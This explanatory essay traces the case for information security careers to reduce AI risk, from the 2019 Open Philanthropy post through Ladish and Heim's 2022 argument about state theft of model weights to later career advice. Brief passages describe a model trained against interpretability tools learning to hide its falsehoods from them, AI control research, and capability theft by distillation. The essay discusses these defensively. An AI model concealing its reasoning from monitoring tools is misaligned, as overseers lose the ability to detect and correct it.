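# Jeffrey Ladish's case for information security careers to reduce AI risk

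## The search for security specialists in effective altruism, 2018 to 2019

Jeffrey Ladish is a security researcher who urges people worried about dangers from artificial intelligence to consider careers in information security. Information security, or infosec, protects information and computer systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, alteration or destruction. Ladish argues that state actors (government hackers or spies, or groups working for them) will try to steal from the companies that build advanced AI, and that too few people are working to stop them. A prime target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run and alter the model.

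Ladish has a degree in evolutionary biology and learned security in industry. He worked as a security engineer at the software company Concur Technologies and then ran security at Reserve, a cryptocurrency company, where his title was Chief Information Security Officer, according to Stanford's *Jeffrey Ladish* profile. He next founded a consultancy, Gordian. Ladish writes on his website that he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, through Gordian. In a talk, Ladish (2024) recalled that in early 2022 he and a colleague, Ben Mann, were Anthropic's entire security team, both working part time. He left Anthropic that year and now directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive abilities of current AI systems, such as hacking.

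The case for information security careers came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and did not start with Ladish. Much of it was already in print in June 2019. Part of the movement focuses on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser worked on these risks at Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, and had been trying without success to hire a security expert. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser 2019) described the failed search on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and suggested that some readers might train for such work. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in a personal capacity, and they thanked Ladish, four other people and staff at half a dozen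 organisations for feedback.

### From theft to catastrophe

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected leading AI projects to face increasingly sophisticated and well-funded attacks as their technology improved. They saw two ways such attacks could end in catastrophe, both involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

In the first scenario, someone malicious or careless steals world-leading technology and deploys AGI before anyone more cautious does. In the second, theft makes a race between developers closer and less stable, so they rush to deploy, with too little time for testing or for alignment research, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

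A footnote to the post explains that the second route does not require a successful theft. Suppose a developer is so far ahead that no rival could catch up on its own for two years. It could spend much of that time on safety checks. But if a rival could copy the system over a weekend, the lead is worth very little, and the developer's managers know it. Zabel and Muehlhauser think that managers who trust their security will be more willing to run long checks. The managers must also want the checks in the first place. Both routes assume that the leading developer is more careful than whoever would steal from it, so the argument is much weaker for a reader who thinks the leading developers are the reckless ones.

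The post has no example of a stolen AI system. Its evidence is the authors' report that, as far as they knew, the view was common among people who had studied AGI strategy for several years, though those people disagreed a good deal about the details and the size of the various risks. Perhaps little other evidence was available in 2019. Ladish returned to the subject in 2022, in a post with the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim that covered the threat much more fully.

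AI companies will hire security staff anyway. Even if the threat is real, whether an altruist should take the job therefore depends on what they would do differently from the person otherwise hired. Zabel and Muehlhauser accepted this, so their newcomer has to be better than the replacement or understand the AI problem better after years of thinking about it. They guessed that such a person would pay more attention to defending against states and to issues specific to AGI. A security job might also give the altruist some general influence inside a leading project, including a chance to push for work on accidents as well as misuse.

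They listed some research uses too, with less confidence, attributing each to "some researchers":

- Alignment research may need the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, including in ways nobody has yet shown.
- AI might first transform the world by automating cyberattack and cyberdefence, and people who know both security and GCRs could study that possibility.
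- Rival AI projects, or rival states, may want to check each other's conduct without giving away secrets. Cryptography has tools that could help, such as the zero-knowledge proof, with which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer might use one to show how it is using its computing power.

### The separate case for biosecurity

In biology, information security often means protecting documents. A researcher who studies countermeasures against different pathogens may write about a gap in a country's defences so that someone can close it, but an attacker could use the same document to exploit the gap. Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that such concerns were already hampering desk research by Open Philanthropy and its grantees on important parts of the subject. Laboratory work on dangerous organisms seemed riskier to them overall, and it requires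 biosafety expertise as well as information security expertise.

States are the main worry here as well. The authors' impression was that many national security specialists in biosecurity believe some governments run bioweapons programmes today, and that cheaper and better synthetic biology could tempt those governments to expand them. Governments are also the likeliest source of sophisticated cyberattacks, so those with the most use for the research may also be the best able to steal it, and a think tank or university department has to keep them out. The biosecurity case therefore does not depend on any assumption about AGI. The authors cite an Arms Control Association page and a 2018 press briefing on American biodefence strategy as evidence that state programmes exist, but they were also persuaded in part by private conversations with people in the field, which outsiders cannot check.

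Ladish commented under the post that DNA synthesis machines, which it had left out, were also a target. Companies that make DNA to order keep lists of sequences they will not produce. An attacker might get past the list and order a banned virus, or might take control of the synthesis equipment. Ladish thought preventing this could be closer to policy than to engineering, since somebody would have to persuade companies and officials that controls were worth the trouble before putting them in place. He did not expect anyone to do this work by default until something went wrong. When another reader asked about protecting nuclear weapons from hackers, he said he knew of a promising project on secure communication between nuclear states and invited people with real expertise to write to him.

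### A vacancy that stayed open

Open Philanthropy began what it called a preliminary search for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had still not filled the post in June 2019. The expert would judge which protective measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees put them in place, and build up a field of security specialists concerned with global catastrophic risks.

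Zabel and Muehlhauser first blamed the market for the difficulty of hiring. Senior security people kept telling them it was a "seller's market", in which good candidates could choose among offers to run large teams on interesting problems, with pay from six to seven figures. Open Philanthropy's job matched no standard title, would add little to a career in the industry, and involved several organisations with different needs, whereas a security chief normally looks after one. The job also involved unusual threat models (worked-out accounts of who might attack, how, and to get what), and experienced candidates did not readily adapt their usual thinking to them.

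Trust was also a concern, because whoever took the job would probably see sensitive information and learn where the grantees' systems were weak. The authors admitted that they knew too little about security to judge candidates well. Grantees may also feel obliged to give a funder's expert access even when they have doubts.

One commenter was not sure that this amounted to a shortage. They had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it hard, but no harder than hiring usually is. They guessed that paying $200 an hour or more would get help even with an unusual arrangement of cloud servers. The authors' side replied that they had tried a few consultants, who had not met their needs. They wanted someone closer to a "security officer", who could think through new threat models, possibly including a targeted attack by a state, design partly custom systems to match, weigh security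 against convenience with the systems' users, and train those users.

That exchange narrows the claim considerably. The search is decent evidence that in 2018 and 2019 it was hard to find a generalist with good judgement who would take a strange job and could be trusted with secrets. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary security engineers were hard to find. The search was also for one vacancy at one employer, and several of the obstacles (the funder's awkward position, the missing job title, the low prestige) were specific to Open Philanthropy. A large AI company could offer high pay, a recognised title and a single organisation to defend.

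### Forecasts and caveats

In the post, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that demand in 2019 was for about 3 to 15 people with serious security expertise in roles focused on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought it "more likely than not" that there would be demand for more than 25 ten years later, in 2029. They considered demand for more than 75 at least "plausible" if AGI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

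A few dozen jobs is not many to retrain for. When a reader asked why some people were advising against the path, one of the authors recalled their main worry as being that there might not be enough important roles in the next couple of decades, and probably fewer than in AI policy. The author replied that the supply of suitable people was even smaller. Few people focus on global catastrophic risks, few of those would suit security work, and even if many of the suitable ones went into it, they might not fill the need.

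The authors argued that people who trained and never found a role in GCR reduction would still have a lucrative and interesting profession, because of the same shortage of security specialists that had made their own search fail. This makes the training much less risky than most career changes. But it also makes hiring harder for grantees, who have to compete with the high pay elsewhere and rely on candidates' goodwill towards the cause to make up the difference.

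Their advice was therefore tentative. They had not looked closely at how to pursue the path, expected the training to be very challenging, and did not know what it would involve or how many of those who tried would succeed. They thought the best candidates would already have a technical background, learn security fairly quickly, and enjoy the field for its own sake. Candidates would also need to be discreet and comfortable with long periods of confidential work. The advice was not to switch without accepting the risk of finding no directly relevant job within a couple of years. When a commenter asked what made the training so hard, they cited mainly the technical difficulty, and to a lesser degree the secrecy and the unusual mix of talents. But the bar they had in mind was closer to "not for people who struggled with maths at school" than to an extreme and specific gift. Another commenter,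 who had once tried to hire a security officer, doubted that a career path could reliably produce good ones and suggested also winning over established specialists.

The post heads the June 2019 list on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum, with 187 points. It won first place and $999 in the Centre for Effective Altruism's contest for the month's best posts (CEA, *EA Forum Prize winners for June 2019*, 2019), and its authors asked for the money to go to charity. One reader complained that it was mostly an organisational announcement, which people had upvoted because of who wrote it. A judge replied that career profiles for neglected fields are valuable whoever writes them, and the reader partly backed down. At least one person immediately acted on the advice by applying for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

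### Where to learn the trade

The authors' best guess was that beginners should join a top industry team at Google or another big technology company, or "maybe" take a relevant government job, for instance at the NSA or GCHQ, the American and British signals intelligence agencies. They noted that the people they had consulted disagreed.

Ladish was among those who partly disagreed. In a comment that called the question "a big area of uncertainty for me", he accepted the advice about Google and similar companies but doubted the advice about government. He thought senior positions in the NSA, the CIA or military intelligence would probably teach a great deal, but he expected junior ones to offer less freedom to choose problems and fewer good mentors. He was also unenthusiastic about startups, since most of them do not value security. Reserve had been an exception. He was in charge of security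 for the whole company there and had to learn how to get people to adopt good practices.

Ladish listed things to look for in a job rather than particular employers. The first was good technical mentorship, which is more likely than average at a big technology company but not guaranteed. The second was experience of real attacks, which requires working somewhere with active enemies and enough attack surface (the technical and human points at which a system can be attacked) to learn what an attack looks like. The third was time on a red team, a group employed to attack a system to find its weaknesses, because he saw no substitute for learning how to break in. The last was practice in putting controls in place with colleagues who are not technical or do not work in security. Ladish thought most of the roles in the post would require this, and some specialists at large companies never have to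 do it. He named three security firms, Trail of Bits, NCC Group and FireEye, as places to get experience that is hard to get elsewhere.

The last item is a better fit than anything in the original advice for the job Open Philanthropy could not fill. A security officer for a handful of small research groups spends much of the week persuading busy people to change their habits, and a narrow post at a giant company is poor preparation for that. Ladish had drawn on his time at Reserve, but he was guessing about government and cited no experience of his own there. The authors' side accepted his doubts, explaining that they were roughly the reason for the "maybe", and added in government's favour that a strong security clearance might let a person learn classified information about repelling state attackers. Ladish then suggested getting the clearance by doing government security work for a contractor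 such as Raytheon, at significantly better pay, instead of taking the junior civil service job.

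## The 2022 argument for protecting AI developers

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, sets out the threat in a follow-up to the 2019 post. It was published on 2 May 2022 on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. Ladish was still at Anthropic. Heim, then at the research organisation GovAI, had a long-standing interest in security but had never worked in it full time. Both wrote in a personal capacity. Muehlhauser gave feedback, and the post borrows from a list of serious breaches he had compiled, so the 2019 and 2022 posts are not two independent opinions. The 2022 post has 134 points and eight comments on the EA Forum, according to Ladish's list of posts there.

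### The argument step by step

The post does not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AGI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, unless its developers build, test and deploy it with extreme caution.
2. States and rival companies will want AGI, or the useful systems that come before it, and some will try to steal them.
3. Those willing to steal are likely to be less careful than the developers they rob.
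4. AI systems are very hard to protect, above all against states.
5. Security is hard to add to a system late.

The conclusion is that safe development of AGI needs an "extraordinary" security effort, and that the effort has to start early.

Ladish and Heim offer the least support for their claim that thieves will be less careful. They simply expect irresponsible or malicious groups to be among the attackers. That is probably true of some attackers, but a state could steal a system and handle it as cautiously as the developer would have. They could have added that a thief gets the finished system without the experience of building it, and so may know less about its faults. Their argument does not depend on this claim alone, because they also expect better security to ease the competitive pressure on developers.

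### Why AI systems are hard to protect

The post explains the security concept of an attack surface using GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The paper describing GPT-3 had 31 authors. Each developer on a project like that has a laptop and some access to the models. Their code usually runs on cloud infrastructure, which has many components. Staff also need systems to collect and clean data and to train and test models. OpenAI also built an interface to give outsiders limited access to GPT-3.

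Outside developers write much of the software used in such a project. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code. A flaw anywhere in the project's software could let an attacker in, and so could a malicious add-on in one developer's browser. Ladish and Heim still regard people as the weakest part, since an attacker can deceive an employee instead of exploiting a flaw in the software.

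A LessWrong commenter who had worked at two American technology giants thought that machine learning tools made security worse. Researchers assemble these tools from large packages in public repositories that hardly anyone polices, and some have unsafe default settings. Solid underlying infrastructure does not help much with these problems.

### Criminals, states and their targets

How hard a system is to defend depends on who is attacking it. Ladish and Heim write that keeping ordinary criminals out of a modern AI project is difficult, but not extraordinarily so. Criminals mostly want money and can go after an easier victim. A state that wants one particular system can spend years and millions of dollars attacking it, and can recruit an insider.

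The post gives several reasons to expect states to try to steal from AI developers. The United States, China, Russia and Israel, among others, were already acting as if AI would improve their drones, submarine detection and hacking tools. Chinese hackers had set a precedent between 2011 and 2013, when they targeted more than 100 American drone companies and stole designs. AI companies were also attractive targets for commercial reasons, having raised $216.6 billion in investment, including at least a couple of billion for companies explicitly pursuing AGI.

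Ladish and Heim worried most that governments might come to see AGI as a strategic technology, as they once saw the atomic bomb, and fear that a rival would get it first. Intelligence agencies can read the same arguments that persuaded effective altruists. A government's beliefs about a system's strategic value matter more than its actual value, so a government may steal a system that has none or ignore one that has a great deal. Ladish and Heim admitted that spies might ignore AGI developers while AGI seemed remote.

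Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarised a Financial Times investigation into spying on technology companies, including a case of a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for a team that monitors Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more of them. Some of those applicants may want wages more than secrets, but the prediction that states would take an interest in AI developers has held up well.

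The post also counts AI developers' suppliers and AI governance researchers as possible targets. Spies often reach a well-defended organisation through the companies that provide its chips, cloud computing or software. A chip designer's plans are also valuable in themselves, particularly to a country that cannot buy the chips because of export bans. Governance researchers may be targets if a state believes they know something strategic about systems in development. Many more organisations therefore need defending, and a policy institute cannot spend as much on security as an AI company can.

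### What past break-ins can prove

Ladish and Heim chose three recent cases to cover the range from expensive technical attacks to cheap social ones.

Pegasus, the expensive example, is spyware that the NSO Group developed and sold to governments for millions of dollars. It gave its users full control of a victim's iPhone. Governments used it against human rights activists, and the post connects it to the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The example is meant to show what an attacker with that kind of budget can do.

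The other two attacks needed few resources. In 2020 hijackers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other prominent people. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole intellectual property from Nvidia, which designs AI chips, probably relying heavily on deceiving people. Teenagers probably carried out the Twitter hijacking, and early hints pointed to teenagers in the Nvidia theft too. If they could get into companies like these, a government presumably could too. In 2026 researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

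These cases do not fully support the conclusion. Ladish and Heim say that good practice could have prevented the Twitter and Nvidia break-ins or made them much more expensive to carry out, which is an argument for ordinary competence. Pegasus is a state-grade attack, but it was used against individuals' phones, not a company with a security department. A list of failures also cannot show how often well-defended organisations withstand attacks, because it leaves out the attacks that were stopped.

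The Manhattan Project, which the post mentions only in passing, fits much better. A government was guarding a wartime weapons programme with enormous stakes, and another state's spies still got in. But it is an awkward example for the post's recommendation that AGI developers have security on a par with national governments, since that level of security failed.

Ladish and Heim's practical advice was modest. They recommended that organisations start with up-to-date devices, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication, then move on to staff training and background checks. They cared less about any specific measure than about getting people to notice the threat and invest early.

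### The security mindset in alignment research

Ladish and Heim also argue that alignment research may need the security mindset, an idea the 2019 post had mentioned in passing. This second argument does not depend on anyone stealing anything. It draws on two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

The argument compares a powerful AI system to the attackers an operating system has to withstand. Attackers search through a huge number of possible inputs for one the designers never considered. The AI system searches through a huge number of possibilities for whatever best achieves its objective, and may also arrive at one its designers never considered. Working under normal conditions is therefore weak evidence that either design will survive such a search.

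One of Ladish and Heim's examples involves interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internals. Suppose the tools repeatedly show that a model makes statements its internal representations mark as false. A researcher might use the tools' output to train the model to stop. Ladish and Heim regard this as a failure of security mindset. They do not explain why, but the likely reason is that such training rewards the model for appearing honest when examined with the tools. The model might become honest, or it might come to represent its falsehoods in a form the tools miss, and the researcher could no longer rely on the tools to distinguish between these outcomes.

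This is a good argument for teaching alignment researchers to think like attackers, but a weaker one for a career in information security, because someone could learn the habit without ever defending a network. Ladish and Heim warn that the mindset is "hard to learn and harder to teach", and propose more contact between the two fields. The complaint later reappeared in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, whose contents list includes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on the "absurd lack of security mindset" at some AI companies.

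### Can anyone keep a top state out?

Several readers agreed that the threat was real but doubted that better security would be enough to counter it. One EA Forum commenter thought that AI labs could defeat most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code, because those states could go through so many insiders and suppliers. The commenter thought that restraining them would take something else, such as treaties or mutually assured destruction. Another commenter doubted that even the largest technology companies could stop a determined group linked to one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

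The commenter who had worked at two technology giants thought a company probably couldn't achieve real security without a state helping to defend it, since even the NSA and the CIA have failed to catch every mole. The company would also have to design, make and run its own hardware, and use software mathematically proven to behave as intended. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need more approvals than the largest plausible number of moles, so a company that feared four moles would require five approvals. Neither of the commenter's former employers went that far. Both, for example, trusted that Intel and AMD had not been compromised.

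Ladish agreed that an ordinary small or medium-sized company could not keep such attackers out. He thought it might be possible with extraordinary effort, but he called this an "untested hypothesis" and wanted people to test whether a given amount of resources can secure a given kind of system. If AGI development turns out to be impossible to secure, he wrote, "that cuts off a lot of potential alignment strategies". For example, the long safety checks that the 2019 post hoped for achieve little if a rival already has a copy of the system.

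The answer is reasonable, but it changes the case. The post says that safe development needs extraordinary security, and the reply concedes that nobody knows whether any amount of security would be enough. Someone who takes up the career on these terms is partly joining an experiment whose results are hard to interpret, because a company that finds no trace of theft may have kept the spies out or may have missed them.

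Ladish's hypothesis still has not had a proper test. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a later LessWrong post, quotes the research institute RAND on how much experts disagree. Some thought fairly moderate protection would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states in a top-priority operation. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that both companies could keep out criminals but not reliably stop skilled government hackers, the same distinction the 2022 post drew. The report does not refute the hypothesis, since neither company seems to have made an effort on the scale Ladish had in mind.

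### Does much knowledge travel by theft?

A LessWrong commenter agreed that stopping states was extremely hard but did not think it mattered much, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another user, who worked in cybersecurity and said they would love it to matter for alignment, said that raising security standards across the AI field looked like a waste of time because researchers learn from papers that others publish on purpose.

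A reader on the EA Forum asked Ladish what secrets were worth keeping, given that outsiders had already built open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E 2. Ladish agreed that the leading labs published a lot of their research, and thought many were being "pretty irresponsible" about it. But he expected them to publish less as their systems grew more powerful and the possible misuses more obvious. He cited OpenAI's decision in 2019 to initially withhold GPT-2's weights as a sign that norms were shifting.

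The objection was strong in 2022, but it is mainly about ideas. A competitor who reads a paper learns how to build something but still has to find the money, chips and staff, while one who steals weights gets the finished product. The commenter who first raised the objection partly conceded this in an edit, saying that misaligned AIs obviously should not leak.

Neither side raised the problem of distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that American agencies including the NSA and the FBI say Chinese companies use distillation to copy the abilities of leading American models. Capabilities can therefore spread against the developer's wishes even if the weights are perfectly guarded, because a distiller only needs access to the model's answers.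 Anyone defending a developer's lead has to monitor how customers use the model as well as who enters the building.

### Could spying be useful?

The EA Forum commenter who doubted that labs could keep states out also noted that espionage can reduce risk. A developer whose spies report that its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety. Spying might also be an imperfect way to check whether countries are keeping to a treaty. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm. Ladish's reply discussed whether labs could be secured but didn't address the possible benefits of espionage.

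Spying can reassure a developer only by showing how far along a rival is, which doesn't require copying the rival's system. Even then, the developer may learn that the rival is close, which would speed everyone up. Like the 2019 post, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the same forums, warns that spies shrink the leader's lead. It adds that they tend to increase enmity between competitors, which makes accidents more likely. On this view, someone worried about AI has reason to oppose espionage even if they don't prefer the victim to the thief. That would help repair the weakest part of the 2022 argument, because it would no longer matter much whether the thief is more reckless than the victim. The argument would still require a leader who would use a lead for safety.

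In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Jordan makes a more radical version of the objection, based on incentives, by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one because doing so would give them no advantage. If theft were impossible, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, which would create a huge incentive to race. One commenter on the 2022 post had already wondered whether fear of theft explained why no company had yet spent a billion dollars training a single model. Another was unconvinced, since film studios spend hundreds of millions on files that anyone can copy. The second commenter seems closer to the truth. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 after warning investors in writing about state-backed attempts to pressure its staff, so the risk of theft has evidently not deterred investment.

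### The costs of security

Ladish was not very worried that people would misuse these skills. When a reader asked whether malicious groups could use the same methods, he agreed that knowing how to break into systems can help attackers as well as defenders. But he thought a few more people learning offensive hacking to protect AGI would change little, because the field was already large and well funded, and incentives in the United States favoured legal work. He was more cautious about using AI to build hacking tools.

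The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. The former employee of the technology giants argued that security costs money and usually slows work, so careful developers fall behind careless ones. Ladish and Heim accepted that robust security would require "difficult tradeoffs" but did not estimate how large they would be. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that many people in AI badly underestimate these tradeoffs. Security strong enough to resist a state would slow all research, and safety research perhaps most of all, because giving many people access to a company's newest models would greatly increase the risk of theft.

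Suppose a careful developer is twelve months ahead of its rivals and strict security would delay it by four months. If the security works, the developer keeps an eight-month lead that theft could otherwise have erased. If a state breaks in anyway, the developer has lost four months for nothing. If the security delays it by fourteen months instead, a less careful rival overtakes it without stealing anything. The case for an extraordinary effort therefore depends on the size of the lead, how much the measures slow the work, and whether they keep attackers out. In 2022 nobody had good figures for any of these.

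## Career advice and training, 2022 to 2026

Ladish and Heim ended their 2022 post by promising a second one on how to tell whether an infosec career suits you, how to move into one, and how people already working on AI risk could use security skills in their jobs. No such post appears among Ladish's EA Forum posts up to September 2024, though he may have published one elsewhere. Most of the practical advice came from other people.

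The closest substitute is a career review by Jarrah Bloomfield for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It appeared on the EA Forum in January 2023. 80,000 Hours credits Ladish as a contributor without saying which parts came from him, so the review is poor evidence of his views.

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to the careers it ranks highest. Its announcement, *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), reported that people at AI labs often said security roles were important and hard to fill. Many employers also wanted recruits who cared about preventing a catastrophe. Like the 2019 post, the announcement presented the training as a fairly safe choice, and it cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and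 2031. Much of this rests on private conversations with employers, who have good reason to want more applicants.

### Testing your fit and getting in

Bloomfield advises people to test their fit by trying the work before committing to it. Free resources such as OverTheWire and HackTheBox teach basic attacks on practice systems, and some universities have teams for capture the flag, a competition in which players break into deliberately weak machines. A beginner could also read about a famous flaw such as Log4Shell and reproduce it in a home lab, or build a web server and then secure it. Bloomfield considers enjoying this kind of tinkering a good sign, but not a requirement.

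These exercises, including HackTheBox, cover only part of the job, because they don't test whether someone can persuade a busy biologist to give up a convenient but unsafe habit. Security staff regularly ask colleagues to work in slower and more annoying ways, and Bloomfield thinks that communicating well can matter as much as technical knowledge.

A computing degree is the traditional route into security, and many employers still require one for entry-level jobs, but many successful practitioners don't have one. Bloomfield describes a second route, starting in IT support or software and then moving into security. One reader worried that the review might nudge people towards university. The reply was that anyone who could already get an entry-level IT job should take it, and that a degree made more sense for those who couldn't.

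Bloomfield prefers defence to offence for a first security job. Defensive staff set up systems, look for weaknesses and advise colleagues, and a small nonprofit needs all three from its only security specialist. Professional hackers mostly work for firms that sell short tests to clients, and they seldom choose the clients. They may also never learn how hard it is to carry out their own recommendations.

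Ladish's 2019 comment had put more weight on time in a red team. The two positions are compatible if that time is short. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours review, who had spent more than six years in the field, cautioned against practising attacks for years to prepare for defensive work. The commenter also said that information security includes different professions, such as writing antivirus software and checking that the antivirus software an employer has bought works properly. The commenter thought that effective altruist organisations mainly needed people who do the second kind of work.

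Bloomfield advises beginners to spend their first few years at an organisation that already does security well, such as a technology company, a bank, a specialist security firm or a government cyber agency, where they can see what good practice looks like and ask experienced people what is feasible. Small high-impact organisations often have nobody to teach them. The advice is sensible, but it means that people who want to protect an AI developer or a biosecurity group should first spend several years working elsewhere.

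### Jobs that mostly produce paperwork

A beginner can follow all of this advice and still end up in a job that doesn't improve security. Bloomfield warns that many organisations have a security department mainly to comply with regulations and standards. When they apply the standards without caring about the results, they get security theatre, visible measures that do little to stop attackers.

One newcomer gave a grim account of this on the EA Forum. After learning that information security was a promising way to do good, they quickly got a job at a large consulting company that had more work than its staff could handle. On a typical project, a consultant would ask whether the client had installed a certain product, hear that it was too expensive, and report that the client was highly insecure. On other projects, consultants rated security from 1 to 5 by intuition and then did arithmetic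 on the scores. Colleagues openly shared tips for seeming to know more than they did. The newcomer instead recommended self-study through securing a home network, playing capture the flag and learning basic cryptography.

The author had spent one year in a junior role and based the account on five projects. Several commenters found it familiar, including one who had built security products for about six years and thought almost the whole software industry was helping companies tick boxes. Bloomfield, by contrast, lists consultancies among the places to learn, but means specialist security firms, which may explain some of the difference. An applicant could ask at interview what the firm's last few clients changed because of its advice.

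The two also differ on certificates. Bloomfield thinks a certificate can help someone get a first job, especially if they have no degree. The disappointed consultant had passed an exam so easy that they were ashamed to have taken it. A specialist at a European energy company replied that some exams do require real ability, such as the one for OSCE, a qualification in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

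### Retraining working engineers

Jason Clinton used the EA Forum to open the first five months of an 18-month security training programme to outsiders, as a book club starting on 1 April 2023. He had led Google's Chrome Infrastructure Security team for three years and had used the programme to staff it partly with ordinary software engineers who were interested in security. Book club members would read two chapters of a manual on how Google secures its systems every two weeks and discuss them online for an hour, with about 11 meetings in total.

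The book club takes about 22 to 33 hours in total, including the reading, and one reader asked how so little could amount to five months of training. Clinton explained that the five months covered the theory, and that his own recruits also practised and sat in on security reviews. Book club members had to arrange their own practice. He wrote that the club was a significant first step towards a career change, but not enough for one. He wanted people with about three years' experience of real production systems, and told a reader that recent graduates would find all of it out of reach.

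Clinton's programme is the best evidence in this advice that ordinary engineers can retrain for security work. It took a year and a half, and the engineers had a working security team to learn from. Clinton reported success but gave no figures, and the engineers he trained had already shown an interest in security.

Some engineers may not need to retrain. A mentor who had advised effective altruists on technology careers for a few years noticed that more of them were asking how to switch to cybersecurity, and posted a warning against an oversupply. The mentor argued that an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is probably more secure than one with a security team and no other technologists, because people who know the fundamentals build systems that are easier to protect. Groups working on AI risk also needed engineers to run their cloud systems. The warning is useful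 for anyone who reads the 80,000 Hours ranking as an instruction to change jobs, although the organisation in the example still needs a security specialist.

### Train the committed or recruit the experienced?

Training people who already worry about AI makes sense if they would do the job better than experienced professionals who don't share that worry. Bloomfield gave a reason to think they would. Standard security advice exists to protect profits and satisfy regulators, whereas someone who understands a nonprofit's goals can design its security around the events it most wants to prevent.

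One reader found this claim surprising and thought the whole argument for the career depended on it. The reader asked whether an organisation could hire an ordinary professional and explain how its needs differed from the norm.

Bloomfield replied with two cases. In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to reduce the risk of an attack that would stop it from achieving its mission. Although the company had explained its motives clearly beforehand, the contractors wrote policies of the kind that reassure customers and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the second case, the security chief of a large technology company suggested that AI labs buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance does nothing to stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The security chief at first answered that nobody could sue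 the lab over that, but then agreed.

The contractors heard the explanation and still missed the point, which supports Bloomfield. But the security chief was persuaded within one conversation, so an employer might be able to teach an experienced professional about unusual threats fairly quickly. Both stories are also about outsiders giving advice, so they provide little evidence of how a full-time employee would do after six months inside the organisation.

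The reader concluded that a consultancy might be the better model, because a few people who understood both sides could help many organisations choose and brief contractors, and relatively few altruists would need to learn security. Another commenter preferred one head of security inside each organisation, with the authority to make decisions and personal responsibility for the outcome. Such a person could tell the chief executive that stealing all the company's intellectual property would cost about $100,000, and find protections that the staff would tolerate. Someone who replied agreed but noted that the people who can do this tend to be senior, while effective altruists tend to be younger.

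The plan to train newcomers has a problem, because judgement about the mission matters most in the senior job, and a newly trained altruist will not be ready for that job for years.

### The preference for experience in 2026

80,000 Hours had largely come to favor recruiting experienced people by 2026. Its review *AI security*, which covers a narrower field, recommends the work mainly to people who already have a professional background in security. They can learn what they need about AI on their own or on the job. An AI specialist would need much longer to learn to think like an attacker, and 80,000 Hours considers the problems too urgent to wait.

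Most leaders in AI safety also lack hands-on security experience and sometimes reinvent old ideas. 80,000 Hours gives the example of AI control, which is research on how to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. Early researchers there overlooked useful concepts from sandboxing, the established practice of running untrusted software in isolation.

80,000 Hours' view bears on the last question that Ladish and Heim left open. They wanted AI researchers to acquire the security mindset, but 80,000 Hours thinks the researchers don't have time and would rather bring in people who already have it.

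The shift comes partly from a change of subject. Bloomfield was writing about protecting any important organisation, including its laptops and payment details. The 2026 review covers guarding against AI systems that might act against their operators, and checking whether countries are keeping to agreements about AI. A generalist with two years' experience could do a lot to secure a small charity's laptops, but much less to help verify an international agreement.

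Experienced security professionals also have to want to work on AI risk. Harriet Farlow founded Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, in 2023. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she recalls that at first she was telling customers to care about something they had never heard of when the only evidence was classified. In a 2026 post submitted to LessWrong, Farlow asked why so few of the world's roughly 5 million cybersecurity professionals seemed to care about AI safety. She attributes this to vendors selling them overhyped AI products for more than a decade, and to employers paying them to prevent ransomware, privacy breaches and bad publicity.

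Farlow markets her own course on compliance and employability. She reports that participants finish it alarmed about AI safety if they have built a model and then seen what happens when someone manipulates it. This is weak evidence about the other 5 million, because she sells the course and its participants or their employers had chosen to pay for it. But it fits the 80,000 Hours view that AI is the easier half to teach.

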